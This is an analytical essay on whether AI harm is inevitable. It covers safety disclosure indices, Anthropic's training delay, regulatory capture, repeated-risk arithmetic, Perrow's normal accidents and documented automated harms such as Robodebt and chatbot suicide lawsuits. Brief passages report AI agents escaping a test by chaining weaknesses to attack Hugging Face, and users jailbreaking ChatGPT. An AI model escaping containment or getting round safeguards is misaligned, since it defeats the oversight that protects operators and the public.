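Customers and investors can reward safety only if they can compare how safe different models are. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, compares the test results that developers published for seven leading models. Almost all the developers reported results on standard capability tests. The results for nine tests of safety and responsible behaviour are mostly missing, and only Claude Opus 4.5 had published results on more than two of them.

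Stanford HAI notes that the companies run their own safety tests but rarely disclose them in a form that outsiders can compare. This is evidence of poor disclosure, which is different from poor safety. Part of the difficulty is that a measure of fairness that suits hiring software may be useless in a hospital. But buyers who care about safety still cannot tell which model to choose, so developers have less reason to compete on it.

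The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on what they reveal about their models. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, but these averages are hard to compare, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). The researchers changed many of the questions in 2025 and scored some companies for the first time, including xAI, which got 14. Much of the earlier rise came from a change in method, because in 2024 companies could submit reports containing information they had never published. In 2025 the researchers had to collect the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic.

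The choice of companies explains only part of the fall, because individual companies' scores also dropped. Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost between two and six points, OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. The new questions could account for some of this, but some companies also stopped publishing information they had published before. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it had used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not.

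The top three companies, led by IBM with 95, all sell mainly to other businesses. Perhaps business customers ask harder questions, which would support the case for market discipline. But Wan and colleagues do not expect current market forces to improve disclosure on many of the subjects where it is worst. Kapoor, who relies on market forces to prevent many accidents, is one of those colleagues.

Companies that use AI seem to find it easier to write policies on responsible AI than to carry them out. In a survey that Stanford HAI ran with the consultancy McKinsey, the share of businesses with no such policies fell from 24 per cent in 2024 to 11 per cent in 2025, but the share that rated their own response to AI incidents as excellent also fell, from 28 to 18 per cent.

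### Anthropic's delay

The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind quickly endorsed Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown. TechRadar complained in *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* that no company had named a model it would delay as a result.

On 30 November, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said the company had postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. *Anthropic delays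 next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical staff from frontier development to work such as alignment.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Six weeks is a large part of a lead of a few months, so the delay could hurt Anthropic even if it does little to slow the field. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) adds that the group thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate is small because Anthropic is delaying one training run while its research continues. It also leaves out the benefit to the public if Anthropic uses the time to make its model harder to steal.

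Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to help develop more capable ones. Lifland expects this to achieve more. If Anthropic kept it up while AI was taking over AI research, Lifland estimates it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. During the wait, they explain, researchers would carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their result does not independently support Lifland's estimate.

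Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer almost laughable. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to a driver in fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 when he ought to stop. After reading the details, he raised the slower speed to 85.

Anthropic's conduct still counts against the simplest version of the racing argument, that no company ever slows down unless a government makes it. But the steps the company has taken on its own fall far short of what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks necessary. He wants the law to impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

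### Companies that ask for rules

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei impatiently compares governments to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Two Axios journalists quoted in Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) take AI companies' appeals for regulation as an admission that the companies "don't trust themselves, or each other" to control AI in an unregulated race. Political Wire offers another explanation, that the companies want regulation to protect their market position and keep out new competitors. Vice President JD Vance voiced a similar suspicion, saying the requests felt like "a bit of a trojan horse", in a remark posted by the journalist Rupar (2026). But he also called for Congress and the White House to agree on rules that address the risks and keep America ahead of China, according to IANS's *Vance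 questions AI firms’ push for regulation* (2026).

The suspicion has precedent. The Vindicator's *Should our federal government regulate artificial intelligence?* (2026) recalls that American airlines gained control of their regulator, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which in 40 years never approved a new major carrier. Political scientists call such control regulatory capture. Rules can also protect large companies without capture. An audit that costs $20 million a year hardly matters to a company with revenue in the billions, but could bankrupt a new rival. Laws that cover only frontier developers spare most small companies this cost, but not those trying to reach the frontier.

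Warnings of danger may also work as advertising, because a company that says its product could escape human control is also saying it is very powerful. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news of the delay and the waiting period, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). The rise is consistent with the warnings working as advertising, but it is equally consistent with investors thinking that the measures would cost Anthropic very little, and one morning's trading is not enough to show which explanation is right.

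Some of Amodei's proposals don't look self-serving. He wants independent evaluators inside every frontier company, and he wants the government to have the power to block dangerous models. Zephyr Teachout accuses the industry of seeking a federal law that would override the states, but Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum standard that states can exceed.

A company can profit from a warning that is true. If the companies are sincere, they are admitting that competition keeps them from being as careful as they should be. If they are only pursuing their own interests, that is hardly a reason to trust them without rules. The charge of self-interest therefore gives little reason to leave the companies unregulated, and matters much more in deciding who should write the rules. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but does not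 want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

The gap between Anthropic's 14 days and the 60 to 90 that Amodei wants in law could reflect either sincerity or cynicism. A sincere company in a race would accept a long wait only if its rivals had to wait too, while a cynical one might propose a long wait because it expected Congress never to pass it. Outsiders will be able to tell the difference more easily if such a bill comes close to a vote, because the cynical company would then have a reason to lobby against it.

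## Whether a repeated risk must end in disaster

If competition keeps companies from reducing a risk far enough, some of it remains every year. Step 5 of the argument holds that a risk run often enough must eventually come true, so widespread harm is inevitable. Scientists and campaigners made the same argument about nuclear war long before anyone made it about AI. Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer best known for his work on cryptography, compares nuclear deterrence to Russian roulette in *Nuclear War*. A man who plays once a day with a 600-chambered revolver has only about a 5 per cent chance of dying in the first month, but if he never stops playing, he will certainly shoot himself. Hellman concluded that even halving the world's nuclear arsenals would leave war inevitable.

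### The arithmetic

Let *p* be the yearly risk, the chance that a disaster happens in a given year if it has not happened before. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − *p*. If *p* never changes, the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one disaster is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 2 per cent, this comes to about 18 per cent after 10 years, 51 per cent after 35 and 87 per cent after 100. At that rate, a disaster is unlikely in any particular decade but slightly more likely than not within a 35-year career.

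The formula is correct, but it assumes that *p* stays the same forever. If the yearly risk changes, the chance of escape over many years is the product of the yearly chances of escape. For small risks, that product is close to *e*^(−*S*), where *S* is the sum of all the yearly risks and *e* is about 2.718. Disaster is certain in the long run only if *S* grows without limit rather than levelling off.

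The table shows the chance of disaster for four risks that all start at 2 per cent.

| Yearly risk | Within 10 years | Within 100 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 2% | 18% | 87% | Certain |
| Falls by 20%, then 10%, then 5% and so on | 13% | 73% | Certain |
| 2% divided by the number of the year | 6% | 10% | Certain |
| Halves every year | 4% | 4% | 4% |

If the risk of disaster is 2 per cent in the first year and halves every year after that, the yearly risks (2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on) never add up to 4, so the chance that disaster ever comes stays just under 4 per cent. For the same reason, nuclear war would not be inevitable even if its yearly risk kept halving without ever reaching zero, a worry the political scientist Joseph Nye considers in The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022). Nye cites a similar calculation by Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen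 bomb, in which a risk of 1 per cent this year that falls by a fifth each year gives a 5 per cent chance of nuclear war for all time.

If the risk each year is 2 per cent divided by the number of the year, the risks in percentage points add up as 2 + 1 + 0.67 + 0.5 and so on. This sum grows more and more slowly but has no upper limit, which makes disaster certain in theory. However, disaster would take some 600 trillion years to become more likely than not, and the universe is only about 14 billion years old, so a disaster can be certain to happen eventually without giving anybody a reason to worry.

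*The Probability of Nuclear War* (Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues, 1989) proved that if the yearly risk falls by a constant proportion, the chance that war ever comes stays below 1, whatever the initial risk. If the reductions shrink at a constant rate, war is certain in the long run. The second row of the table shows such a case, with the risk levelling off at about 1.3 per cent a year. Safety work could easily follow that pattern, since engineers tend to fix the easiest faults first. To avoid disaster for good, they would have to keep cutting the risk by the same proportion after the easy fixes had run out.

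### What changes the yearly risk

Nye thinks coin flips are a misleading model of nuclear war because one flip has no effect on the next, whereas people react to what has happened. The risk of war was lower in 1963 because it had been so high during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. A frightening AI failure might reduce later risk in the same way. The AI executive who expects regulation only after a Chernobyl-sized disaster seems to hope so.

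A run of safe outcomes can make people more willing to accept a risk. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened at NASA before the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, but each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. By the night before the launch, engineers who wanted to delay had to prove that flying was unsafe. NASA overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts.

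Barkett and colleagues believe that AI companies are drifting in a similar way, treating each release without a disaster as evidence that both the model and the tests it passed are good enough. They admit that they cannot prove this. Safety researchers have resigned and companies have rewritten their safety policies, but both could also happen at companies that are learning. They suggest looking at what comes before each policy change. They expect companies that are learning to respond to new safety findings, and companies that are drifting to respond to competitors. Until someone makes that comparison, nobody can say whether this pressure is raising or lowering the yearly risk.

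Uncertainty about *p* matters too. Suppose an expert thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 4 per cent or zero. The average is 2 per cent, but the chance of disaster within 100 years is 49 per cent, not the 87 per cent that a constant 2 per cent risk would give, and it can never exceed 50 per cent. Each safe year makes it more likely that the risk was zero all along, so the expert's estimate should fall. It is therefore a mistake to put an average of expert opinions straight into the formula. The underlying risk will also change over long periods, according to a comment under *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip*.

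Growing use can raise the yearly risk even as each task becomes safer. If AI agents carry out 10 million tasks in the first year, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster, the risk that year is 1 per cent. Suppose the number of tasks then triples each year while developers halve the risk per task. By the fifth year, each task is 16 times safer, but there are 81 times as many tasks, so the yearly risk is 5 per cent. If use then stopped growing while the halving continued, the yearly risk would start to fall immediately, and the chance of a disaster ever happening would be about 17 per cent. Rapid growth therefore makes disaster inevitable only if safety never catches up.

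The case for inevitability is much stronger for small failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to the queries people send to chatbots. If a model answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, it will give one harmful answer a day on average. The chance of at least one is about 63 per cent on any given day and 99.9 per cent over a week. Angell and colleagues note that developers have made harmful answers much rarer, but that people send models billions of queries a day.

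Testing may not reveal these failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extend the formula to queries with different risks and point out that a model can behave safely in a small trial but still fail in wide use. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99.9 per cent chance of missing a fault that occurs in one query in a million.

Harmful answers are therefore almost certain. But most of them injure nobody, because an injury requires the person asking to act on the answer and other safeguards to fail. To argue that disaster will follow, proponents need to explain how small failures turn into large ones.

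### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that combine complex interactions with tight coupling. The book grew out of his study of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. Such accidents may be rare, but he called them normal because they arise from the way the system is built. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) clearly defines both complex interactions and tight coupling.

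Interactions are complex when parts of a system can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped from the reactor. A control room light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Barkett and colleagues write that other instruments gave partly contradictory readings, in a combination the operators' training had not covered. The operators misunderstood the state of the reactor and acted on that misunderstanding, and part of the core melted. "The system caused the accident, not the operators", Perrow wrote, in a line quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019).

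Coupling is tight when a change in one part rapidly affects others, leaving little time to step in. Some of the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX relied on a single sensor. When the sensor gave false readings, the software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down, and the pilots could not override it in time. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The crashes show the danger of tight coupling, but they were not full normal accidents in Perrow's sense, because one bad sensor was enough to start them and Boeing could have made the software compare two sensors.

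Either property is easier to manage without the other. A university is complicated, but it can find a replacement if a professor falls ill. A railway is tightly coupled, but its managers can foresee most of what might go wrong. In a system with both properties, people can neither predict the failure nor stop it once it starts.

Perrow also thought that adding safety devices might not help, because each one is another part that can fail. Dulac and colleagues cite the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where a piece of metal installed for extra safety broke off in 1966 and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

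Maas (2018), in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, argues that many AI systems have both properties to an even greater degree than nuclear plants. Their workings are opaque, and they can act too fast for a supervisor to intervene. Maas warns that operators may not recognise a near miss, so they may get few chances to learn before a serious accident. He therefore wants regulators to treat large, cascading errors as inevitable. But he makes exceptions for systems whose decisions take effect slowly, such as software that advises on prison sentences, and for fields such as healthcare, where everyone involved wants safety. Neither exception applies on a battlefield, where speed is an advantage and opponents try to make each other's systems fail.

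Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy conclude in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (2023) that "it is only a matter of time" before AI has a normal accident. They add two properties to Perrow's list. AI is widely available, so failures can start almost anywhere, and it is incomplete, because a model that works in one setting may fail in another. But they concede that AI at the time was not tightly coupled, since few systems connected one model to another, and was unlikely to cause severe destruction or death. Their prediction depends on developers connecting models to each other and to important equipment.

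Developers have since done some of this. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped their test by exploiting several weaknesses in sequence. This supports the claim about coupling, but in Perrow's accidents, such as Three Mile Island, the faults combined by chance. An agent searching for a way out can combine them deliberately, so an estimate based on the odds of each safeguard failing by accident may greatly understate the risk.

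Still, calling AI complex and tightly coupled is not enough to show that an accident will happen. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reasonably argues that anyone applying Perrow's theory to a particular use of AI should explain which interactions would cause the failure. A chatbot that drafts letters for a clerk to check is loosely coupled, even if the model is opaque. Perrow's theory would apply much better to agents that can change each other's instructions and run commands on a power company's computers.

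### Organisations that rarely fail

Other researchers studied organisations that do dangerous work for years with few serious accidents, and called them high-reliability organisations. Their best-known cases are American aircraft carriers and air traffic control. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists what these organisations have in common, including constant training, backup systems and a culture that puts safety first. Perrow thought an organisation had to choose between firm central control and letting people on the spot decide. High-reliability organisations seem to manage both, because everyone shares the same goals but people close to a problem can act on it. On a carrier, for example, even the most junior sailor on deck can halt flight operations.

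Dulac and colleagues doubt that these cases refute Perrow. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep planes well apart, which gives them time to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay a landing or send the plane elsewhere. Both systems are therefore loosely coupled, and Perrow would have expected them to be fairly safe. The people who run them also know almost everything about how their equipment works, while nobody understands a frontier model that well. And a company racing to release a model is more like a carrier at war, where safety has to compete with other goals.

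But Dulac and colleagues also consider Perrow too pessimistic, because he treated backup devices as the only engineering solution. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen the coupling. They can put lifeboats on a ship without predicting every way it might sink. Bianchi and colleagues similarly suggest that a car that takes spoken orders through a language model should ask the passenger to confirm before it acts. Maas recommends using a variety of AI systems, so that one fault does not affect them all.

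The accidents Perrow predicts are therefore inevitable only as long as people keep the designs that cause them. But tightly coupled systems are often faster and more efficient. A company that makes its agents wait for a person to approve each action may lose customers to one that doesn't, which brings the argument back to step 3.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, also challenge the idea that disaster is inevitable. They argue that people knew of the hazards before disasters such as Chernobyl and Bhopal but did not act, for political, economic and organisational reasons. If so, these disasters were avoidable, but AI companies may also fail to act if they are under the same pressures. Kroll and colleagues think organisations can make AI safer but never "solve" safety, because it needs continual work.

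Commercial aviation is the most encouraging example. Issues in Science and Technology's *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars* credits part of the industry's progress to America's National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes and draws lessons from each one. In 2017, for the first time in the jet age, nobody died in a commercial passenger jet crash. Total harm had fallen for decades while air travel grew enormously. The next year, a 737 MAX crashed for the first time. Barkett and colleagues report that Boeing's own employees had done much of the safety certification that the regulator was supposed to oversee.

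Aviation shows that a repeated risk does not have to grow with use. But aviation has binding standards and investigators independent of the manufacturers, so its record does not show that AI would become safe without regulation. Airlines also learned from crashes that killed hundreds of people at a time but left the rest of the industry able to apply the lessons. Barkett and colleagues warn that a large enough AI failure might leave no chance to recover and no clear evidence of its cause.

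### Waiting longer than the system lasts

Even if an accident is inevitable, it may be too far off to matter. Williams and Yampolskiy explain this with a common picture of safety, in which each safeguard is a slice of Swiss cheese with holes that slowly move. Given enough time, the holes will line up and an accident will get through. But they quote Shrivastava, Sonpar and Pazzaglia, who were trying to reconcile Perrow with the high-reliability researchers: "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes". The holes may take far longer to line up than anyone expects to use the system.

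*Reconciliation can lead to better application* (Shrivastava, Sonpar and Pazzaglia, 2009) reports that Perrow disagreed. He replied that normal accidents are inevitable whether or not an organisation follows high-reliability practices, and that complexity and coupling do not depend on how long a system has been running. That may be true, but it does not establish how soon an accident will happen. If a plant has a yearly risk of one in 10,000 and closes after 30 years, its chance of ever having the accident is about 0.3 per cent. The owner still has to take that risk into account, but can reasonably disregard the claim that an accident is inevitable.

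A regulator responsible for 1,000 such plants cannot ignore it, because the chance that at least one of them has the accident within 30 years is about 95 per cent. Shrivastava and colleagues' argument is therefore much more reassuring about a single system than about an industry. It is also less reassuring about AI than it first appears, because a company may retire a model after a year or two but moves its users to a new one, which may have the same faults and more power to act. The risk should therefore be counted over the whole series of models, which no company plans to end.

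### A claim that could turn out wrong

In 1960, the British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow called nuclear war within a decade "a mathematical certainty". The decade passed without one, which showed he was wrong. In the 1980s, the anti-nuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott used the same phrase, but the words Nye quotes give no date, so no number of years without a nuclear war could refute her prediction.

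The claim that unregulated AI will "eventually" cause disaster is hard to disprove. If no disaster has happened by 2050, its supporters can say that one will happen later. If they have not defined disaster in advance, they can count almost any bad cyberattack as one. And because regulation is a matter of degree, they can say that governments prevented harm by regulating AI just enough.

Adding a date to the prediction helps, but a period without disaster is weaker evidence than it seems. Even a yearly risk of 5 per cent would have given a 60 per cent chance of getting through Snow's decade without a nuclear war. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Hellman concedes that nobody can tell whether the yearly risk of nuclear war is 1 per cent or 2 per cent, but he thinks it is possible to rule out much higher and much lower figures. The record of modern chatbots rules out very little because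 it goes back only to late 2022. With a yearly risk of 10 per cent, there would be a 66 per cent chance of four years without a catastrophe. The weaker models of 2022 are also a poor guide to today's.

A testable version of the claim needs a condition, a date, a threshold and a way to settle whether AI was responsible. For example:

*If companies can still release frontier models in the United States without meeting binding federal safety standards, then by the end of 2036 a failure or misuse of AI will kill at least 1,000 people or cause at least $100 billion of damage within a single year, and an official inquiry will find that this would not have happened without AI.*

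The figures are only illustrative, but anyone making such a claim has to choose figures in advance. The claim is wrong if the condition still holds at the end of 2036 and no such event has occurred. If Congress passes binding standards in 2030 and no such event has occurred by then, the forecast no longer applies, and neither side can count it as a victory.

Someone who believes that the yearly risk is 2 per cent should say that there is an 18 per cent chance of widespread harm over ten years, not that it will happen. One event cannot prove such a forecast right or wrong, but if a forecaster gives 18 per cent to each of 50 different events, about nine of them should happen. Years without harm would count more strongly against an estimate of 20 per cent a year, which gives only an 11 per cent chance of ten years without such an event and a less than 4 per cent chance of fifteen.

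## Harms that deployed AI has already done

Besides making forecasts, people who expect widespread harm from AI point to people who have lost benefits, savings, their liberty or a child, and argue that the harm has already begun. The cases vary greatly in how many people they affected and in how strong the evidence is that AI was responsible. In some, a court or an official inquiry has established AI's part, or the organisation that used it has admitted a fault, but in others there is only a lawsuit.

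### Six mechanisms

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) identifies six ways that AI comes to hurt people, three of them intentional. The report, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws on more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection of press reports.

- *Harm by design*: the developer builds the system to do the harm. The South Korean web portal Naver allegedly rigged its search algorithm to favour its own services over competitors'.
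- *Misuse*: a user turns an ordinary system to a harmful purpose. In 2023, members of the forum 4chan used ElevenLabs' voice software to make celebrities appear to say hateful and violent things.
- *Attacks*: someone tricks or breaks into an AI system. Soon after ChatGPT's release, users found prompts that got round its safeguards and obtained instructions for committing crimes. Most other attacks in the database were experiments that hurt nobody.
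- *AI failure*: the system makes mistakes. Arkansas used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would receive. It mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and miscalculated the hours of more than 19 per cent of the people in the programme.
- *Failure of human oversight*: the people checking the system do not catch its mistakes. A testing company used voice recognition to look for cheats in an English test that immigrants to Britain took. The software flagged 97 per cent of recordings as suspicious, which should have made the reviewers doubt it, but they declared more than half of those tests invalid. The government cancelled thousands of visas.
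- *Integration harm*: the system works, but using it in that setting does damage. Chicago's gunfire detectors led to about 70 police dispatches a day, twice as many as before. Officers then reached emergency callers more slowly and were less likely to make an arrest.

AI failure played a part in 89 of 200 randomly sampled incidents, more than any other mechanism. The database depends on journalists, so these proportions partly reflect what makes news, and Hoffmann suspects that the database undercounts integration harm.

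Hoffmann also found that a system's capability was a poor predictor of how much harm it did. Many of the incidents involved simple, single-purpose software, so rules that covered only frontier models would not have prevented them. This may be less true of AI agents, since the study appeared nine months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

### Automated decisions on benefits

Governments automate benefit decisions to catch fraud and reduce staff costs. This harms people when the software flags an unusual record as a sign of fraud and the claimant has to prove otherwise.

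From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to help choose which childcare benefit claims its staff would examine. Lacking Dutch citizenship raised an applicant's risk score. Staff then applied a very harsh rule that could make a family repay the whole benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, over a small paperwork mistake. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, and the cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. But the wrongful accusations began years before the model was introduced, and officials demanded the money. The model probably made the injustice worse and more discriminatory without being its main cause.

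Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS that compared claimants' records with their employers' and could find a claimant guilty of fraud without any human review. It accused about 40,000 people. The agency demanded that they repay the benefits, plus a penalty of four times the amount, and took the money from their wages and tax refunds. When the state later reviewed 22,427 of the automatic findings, it concluded that 93 per cent were wrong. Michigan eventually agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

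The evidence about private insurers is much weaker. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) mentions a 2023 allegation that an American insurer used predictive software to systematically deny care to elderly patients after they left hospital. The insurer disputes the allegation, and no court has ruled on it.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme reached far more people than either of these government systems. Beginning in 2015, the government took the annual income of people on benefits from tax office records, averaged it over the 26 fortnights of the year, and compared the result with what they had told the welfare agency. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. She is entitled to every payment, but averaging makes it look as though she earned A$1,000 a fortnight all year and hid it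 while claiming, so the government sends her a bill.

Through its automated Robodebt scheme, the Australian government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. A royal commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices, and in 2023 it condemned the scheme as "crude and cruel". In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

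Robodebt seriously harmed a very large number of people, but it counts as AI only if AI means any software that does work people used to do. Its calculation was simple division, and the software learned nothing from data. The EU's AI Act excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. If we accept the looser definition, AI has already caused serious harm on a large scale, and we don't need a forecast to show that it can.

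It seems fairest to treat Robodebt as evidence about automation rather than machine learning. Staff used to check a discrepancy before raising a debt, but the government largely removed that check and multiplied the number of cases. Officials could do the same with a modern AI system, and its errors might be harder to expose. Anyone with payslips could show that Robodebt's averaging was wrong, but a claimant would struggle to find the error in a model with billions of parameters.

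The scheme was also illegal, which makes it an awkward example of "unregulated" AI. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that it could not base a debt on averaged income alone. Other courts also applied existing laws. An Arkansas judge stopped the state's care algorithm in 2018 because officials had not given the public proper notice of it. In 2020 a Dutch court struck down SyRI, a different fraud-detection system, for violating the right to private life. Michigan's supreme court ruled in 2022 that victims could seek damages under the state constitution.

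Existing law therefore covered these harms, but it worked slowly. In 2017, a member of Australia's appeals tribunal ruled against income averaging in five cases, and the government neither appealed nor stopped using the method. In the Netherlands, the highest administrative court upheld the harsh repayment rule until 2019. Claimants had no official with the power to check the system before it sent out demands, or to shut it down after the first ruling against it.

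These are some of the best-documented cases of automated harm, but they give little support to the claim in step 3 of the argument that competition between companies causes harm, because the operators were governments with no competitors. A law aimed only at technology companies would not have applied to those governments.

### Chatbots and suicide

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intimate conversation with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother's suit was the leading case among those the company agreed to settle in January 2026. The suit formally ended on 15 October, with no terms on the public record (Moen, 2026, *ai chatbot lawsuits*). As of 25 October, no court had held any chatbot company liable for a death or injury.

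Character.AI filed for bankruptcy three days before that suit ended. Investors had valued it at more than a billion dollars in 2023, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Any family that sues it now will have to compete with its other creditors.

The lawsuits describe a gradual process in which a lonely user confides more and more in a chatbot that is always available and tends to agree with him, and the chatbot goes along with his despair when a friend would have got help. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen et al., 2026) points out that no single message in such a relationship has to break a safety rule, so tests that check one reply at a time will miss the danger. OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, though it did not attribute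 any particular death to this.

OpenAI now faces far more of these suits than Character.AI did. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denies causing his death, and says that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he got around its safeguards. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in Lebanon, told KQED that ChatGPT had led the boy to believe a character like his was bound to suffer (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*). Habib's suit is one of 33 coordinated in San Francisco (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). Some of the suits concern other mental harm rather than a death. Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix,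 *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

The number of lawsuits does not show whether chatbots cause suicides. About 720,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year, or roughly nine in every 100,000. At that rate, if a billion people use chatbots, about 90,000 users will die by suicide each year even if chatbots have no effect. Many of them will have told a chatbot about their distress, as others write about it in a diary. Chatbots may also talk some people out of suicide, and a count of lawsuits leaves those cases out.

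The transcripts are better evidence because they show what the chatbot wrote in a person's last weeks, which investigators can rarely reconstruct for a conversation between people. A jury could reasonably conclude from them that a chatbot had contributed to a death, but no jury has yet had the chance to decide. In individual cases the harm is extremely severe, and AI's causal role is plausible but so far only alleged. The total harm is unknown.

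### Fraud with cloned voices and faces

In early 2024, news emerged that a finance employee in Hong Kong had transferred about $25 million after a video call with faked versions of several colleagues. The victim's employer, the engineering firm Arup, later confirmed that the criminals had used fake voices and images, so AI was almost certainly involved.

The best totals come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the first to count AI-related complaints separately. Americans filed 22,364 of them in 2025 and reported losing $893 million. The average loss was about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all internet crime. People aged 60 or over filed 14 per cent of the complaints but lost 39 per cent of the money.

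| Type of crime | AI-related losses | All reported losses | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $632 million | $8.6 billion | 7.3% |
| Fake business emails | $30 million | $3.0 billion | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $19 million | $2.1 billion | 0.9% |
| Romance and other confidence fraud | $19 million | $0.9 billion | 2.0% |
| All internet crime | $893 million | $20.9 billion | 4.3% |

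Most of the money that victims reported losing to AI-related fraud went to investment scams, in which criminals use AI to hold thousands of different conversations at once and to make videos of celebrities recommending the scheme. The best-known AI fraud is a phone call in a cloned voice, in which a grandchild seems to be begging for bail money. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to such "distress" scams, about half of one per cent of the AI-related total.

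These figures could be too low or too high. They cover schemes whose victims mentioned AI, as PPC Land explains, and victims who don't recognise a fake won't mention it. The FBI takes the $8.6 billion lost to investment fraud as a sign that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. The FBI may be right, but it also notes in the same report that gangs in South-East Asia run many of these schemes with trafficked workers, who don't need AI to type messages. In other cases, criminals used AI but could have committed the fraud without it. So the $893 million measures fraud in which victims noticed AI, and the amount that AI added to fraud could be quite different.

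### Sexual images of real people

Image software can turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude in seconds. The victim may never have used AI, and controls on her own account cannot protect her.

In 2023, boys in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used a commercial app to make nude images of about 20 girls at their school and shared them in group chats. A youth court later sentenced 15 of the children responsible to a year's probation.

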